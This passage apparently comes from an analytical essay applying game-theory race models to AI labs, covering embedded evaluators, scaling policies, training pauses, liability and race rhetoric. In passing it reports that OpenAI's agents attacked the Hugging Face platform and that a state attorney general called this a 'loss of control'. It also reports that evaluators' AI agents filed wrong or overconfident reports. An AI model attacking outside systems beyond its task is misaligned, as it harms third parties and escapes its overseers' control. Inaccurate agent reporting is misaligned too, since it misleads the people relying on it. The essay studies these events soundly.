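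Two of the models can explain what happened. In a cheap-talk model, the promise made OpenAI look responsible, and OpenAI could break it without penalty because no outsider could check it. In a contest model, OpenAI could have meant what it said and then found that it needed the chips for its products. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, supported the second explanation when he resigned, writing that safety had come second to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

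The OpenAI case supports the assumption that labs can hide their alignment spending, at least for a time. But people inside the company knew about the shortfall, and it became public after ten months. Rivals that wanted to respond would have had to wait that long and then trust anonymous sources. The case is therefore closer to the games with slow, unreliable detection than to those with complete secrecy.

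### What evaluators inside the labs can see

Outsiders gained much better access to Anthropic in 2026. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed the company to admitting a team of outside evaluators with access like that of employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified.

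This access doesn't make alignment spending public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't share everything about its safety work partly because information about its computing power and training is commercially sensitive. METR's team may learn how much computing power goes to alignment, but rivals would learn the figure only if METR could publish it. In game terms, METR is a referee who reads the forms and announces a verdict. A verdict could be more useful than the figure, because a lab can spend a lot on poor alignment work.

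Inspectors can also carry secrets from one lab to another. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing. In the repeated games, monitoring reveals only contributions, but a real lab has to weigh the benefit of proving it is careful against the risk of giving away part of its lead.

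Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators employee-like access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announces agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four will receive whatever each assessment needs from a list that includes unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, but doesn't mention budgets.

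Several critics think OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons such as security or intellectual property, and can choose which employees Apollo talks to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that they don't have the access Altman described.

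Evaluators' chance of finding neglected safety work depends on who chooses what they see. Suppose a lab neglects safety in one of its ten projects, and evaluators have time to examine five. They have a 50 percent chance of finding the neglected project if they choose at random, but possibly none if the lab chooses. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial safeguard. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and is allowed to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn where it couldn't look.

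Evaluators who get access to a lab may still miss what matters. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

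Labs may admit evaluators so that rivals will believe their promises to slow down, which would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, or to reassure customers, investors or governments, which would fit a signalling model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments to the White House. If rivals were the main audience, labs would want evaluators to report quickly on internal capabilities. But METR's right to publish on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices is at least as useful to the public as to rivals.

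### Do labs hold back when their rivals do?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Earlier versions promised to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

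Anthropic had loosened the policy before. In 2023 it promised to define each risk level before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had applied third-level safeguards to a new model without publishing everything it had promised about the fourth level. Anthropic replied that a later revision had replaced the 2023 promise, and that its policy did say which capabilities would require the fourth level. Whichever side is right, a company can change a policy it wrote itself, so other labs can't treat such a policy as a binding commitment.

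After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026), and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed only to the first, the evaluators. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third was for governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. In November he called for legislation with five elements, including limits on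 how fast AI can take over its own development. He still rejects a complete pause as impractical and undesirable. An essay on OpenAI's website also combines a promise to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" with a call for broader interventions.

Later in September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord, which UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The accord is voluntary, and in Gan's model it wouldn't end the race because it doesn't limit speed.

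At least two models could explain each of these events.

| Event | Possible explanations | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's new scaling policy | A stag hunt, in which a lab rushes if it expects its rivals to rush; or the race by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only a lab with a clear lead can afford much safety | Whether Anthropic would pause with a small lead if its rivals had also paused |
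| The training pauses | Fudenberg and Koh's pacing, in which each firm matches the other's speed; or private precaution, in which each company protects itself from its own accidents | Whether a lab pauses after a rival's accident when it has had none itself |
| Amodei's call to slow down | A stag hunt, in which labs will slow down if they trust one another; or the race by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms want rules that bind everyone | Whether labs slow down once they can check on one another, even without penalties |
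| The White House accord | The voluntary agreements modelled by Han and colleagues, which firms keep because cheats pay a penalty; or cheap talk, which free riders sign too | Whether a company that breaks the accord suffers for it |

The pauses are not clear evidence of conditional cooperation, because each lab might have paused even if the other hadn't existed. Both labs had just learned how dangerous their agents could be, and Amodei writes that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. The pauses were also short. Two weeks is less than 1 percent of the 51 months that Gan's common rule adds to the takeoff period.

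Altman's promise about evaluators is clearer evidence of one lab responding to another, because he made it in direct reply to Amodei. But OpenAI's terms are weaker than a strategy of exactly matching its rival would have produced. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented its assessments as a way of meeting the accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. An industry agreement that asks for less than the most careful company already does can bring some labs up to the minimum while giving others an excuse to do no more.

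Amodei also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks labs should slow down now because today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes pacing more attractive. But Amodei also says that capabilities have been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and in the model faster capability growth makes restraint less attractive, because a firm that keeps pace with safety research gives up more growth. Labs would then be more willing to slow down only if they also thought racing had become much more dangerous, and the Hugging Face attack may have persuaded some of them that it has.

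### What the games leave out

Nearly all the games treat a lab as one player with one goal. *404 ALIGNMENT NOT FOUND* is an exception, because its players work for the same lab. Kahn's sources say the Superalignment team's budget resulted from a struggle inside OpenAI. Most of them said the team's problems grew worse after Sutskever joined the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, though one said the problems had existed from the start. When Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence to win it more computing power. In a game where one player decides for the whole lab, that budget would represent the company's considered view of the danger.

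Employees can also leave. Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. If racing drives safety-minded people away, it hurts a lab more than the games assume, but the people who remain may be more willing to race.

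Labs also differ in how well they could survive falling behind. When Trout wrote in 2025, many AI startups were spending far more than they earned. He thinks their managers worried less about a rare disaster than about falling behind, which could drive away investors and force a startup to close or sell itself. For such a company, coming second might be hardly better than a catastrophe, which Armstrong and colleagues would represent as high enmity. In their model with public capabilities, a desperate rival can make a secure lab less careful too. A leader that is 0.2 ahead can choose a safety level of 40 percent without losing its place if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only 20 percent if the runner-up's enmity is 1.

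Most games give all the players the same information about the risk, but people in the industry disagree about it. Trout cites estimates of 10 to 25 percent from Amodei for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and of 10 to 20 percent from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton for human extinction within three decades. When any lab can cause the disaster, the risk depends most on the most optimistic lab. If five labs independently judge a dangerous technology, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe enough to release, the chance that at least one releases it is 67 percent.

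People also disagree about how much labs can reduce the risk. Amodei believes that careful developers can make it very small. Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. A race model can't settle the question, because its designer has to decide, before anyone plays, how much safety a unit of alignment work adds.

Governments appear in some games as rivals, but they also make rules and take companies to court. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. State attorney general Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The threat of a lawsuit gives a lab a reason for caution that the simple public-goods game leaves out. Governments may also want their own country to win the race, as the players of Intelligence Rising often did, so adding a government to a game doesn't necessarily make the outcome safer.

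Liability can make a lab pay for some of the harm it causes other people. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees.

Trout thinks the largest technology companies could pay $20 billion in damages after an accident, but that many startups could not. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would behave very differently if they had to keep that much cash in reserve, because competition and optimism influence them more. He proposes compulsory catastrophe insurance, preferably from a single specialised insurer that the companies own together, which could inspect each lab and charge careless ones more. In the four-lab game, this would be like adding a referee who loses money whenever a lab free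 rides. Trout also gives examples of insurers in other industries that failed at this, including some that underpriced their policies to win customers or helped customers hide information.

### Do race models encourage racing?

Describing AI development as a race may make people more likely to race, and a mathematical model of a race could make that description sound more authoritative than it is. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) examine the risks of this description separately from the risks of a real race. The dangers they discuss include developers cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional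 hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen used the idea in an essay against AI safety regulation.

Talk of a race could start one in the stag hunt from the first section. There, a lab holds back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. A lab that puts that chance at 80 percent holds back. If talk of a race lowers its estimate to 60 percent, it rushes, which gives its rival a good reason to rush too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same talk changes nothing, because both labs would have rushed anyway.

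Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerating how much a small lead matters can also do harm. In their model, if two equally capable labs with enmity 1 both believe that decisiveness is 20 when it is really 5, they cut their safety from 40 to 10 percent.

Modellers can reply that labs already know they have rivals, and that a model can show when restraint is in a lab's own interest. Abraham and colleagues and *The Manhattan Trap* have done this for countries. Someone who avoided studying races could not tell a government that a race it considered inevitable was really a stag hunt.

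This defence works well for a model whose assumptions readers can examine, but less well for a slogan or a game that players can win only by racing. Players of such a game may remember that everyone raced and forget that the designer chose the payoffs. Researchers could measure the effect of framing by giving people the same stag hunt with two introductions, one calling it a race and the other a shared safety problem. If people rushed more often when the game was called a race, designers would have a reason to change how they present their games.
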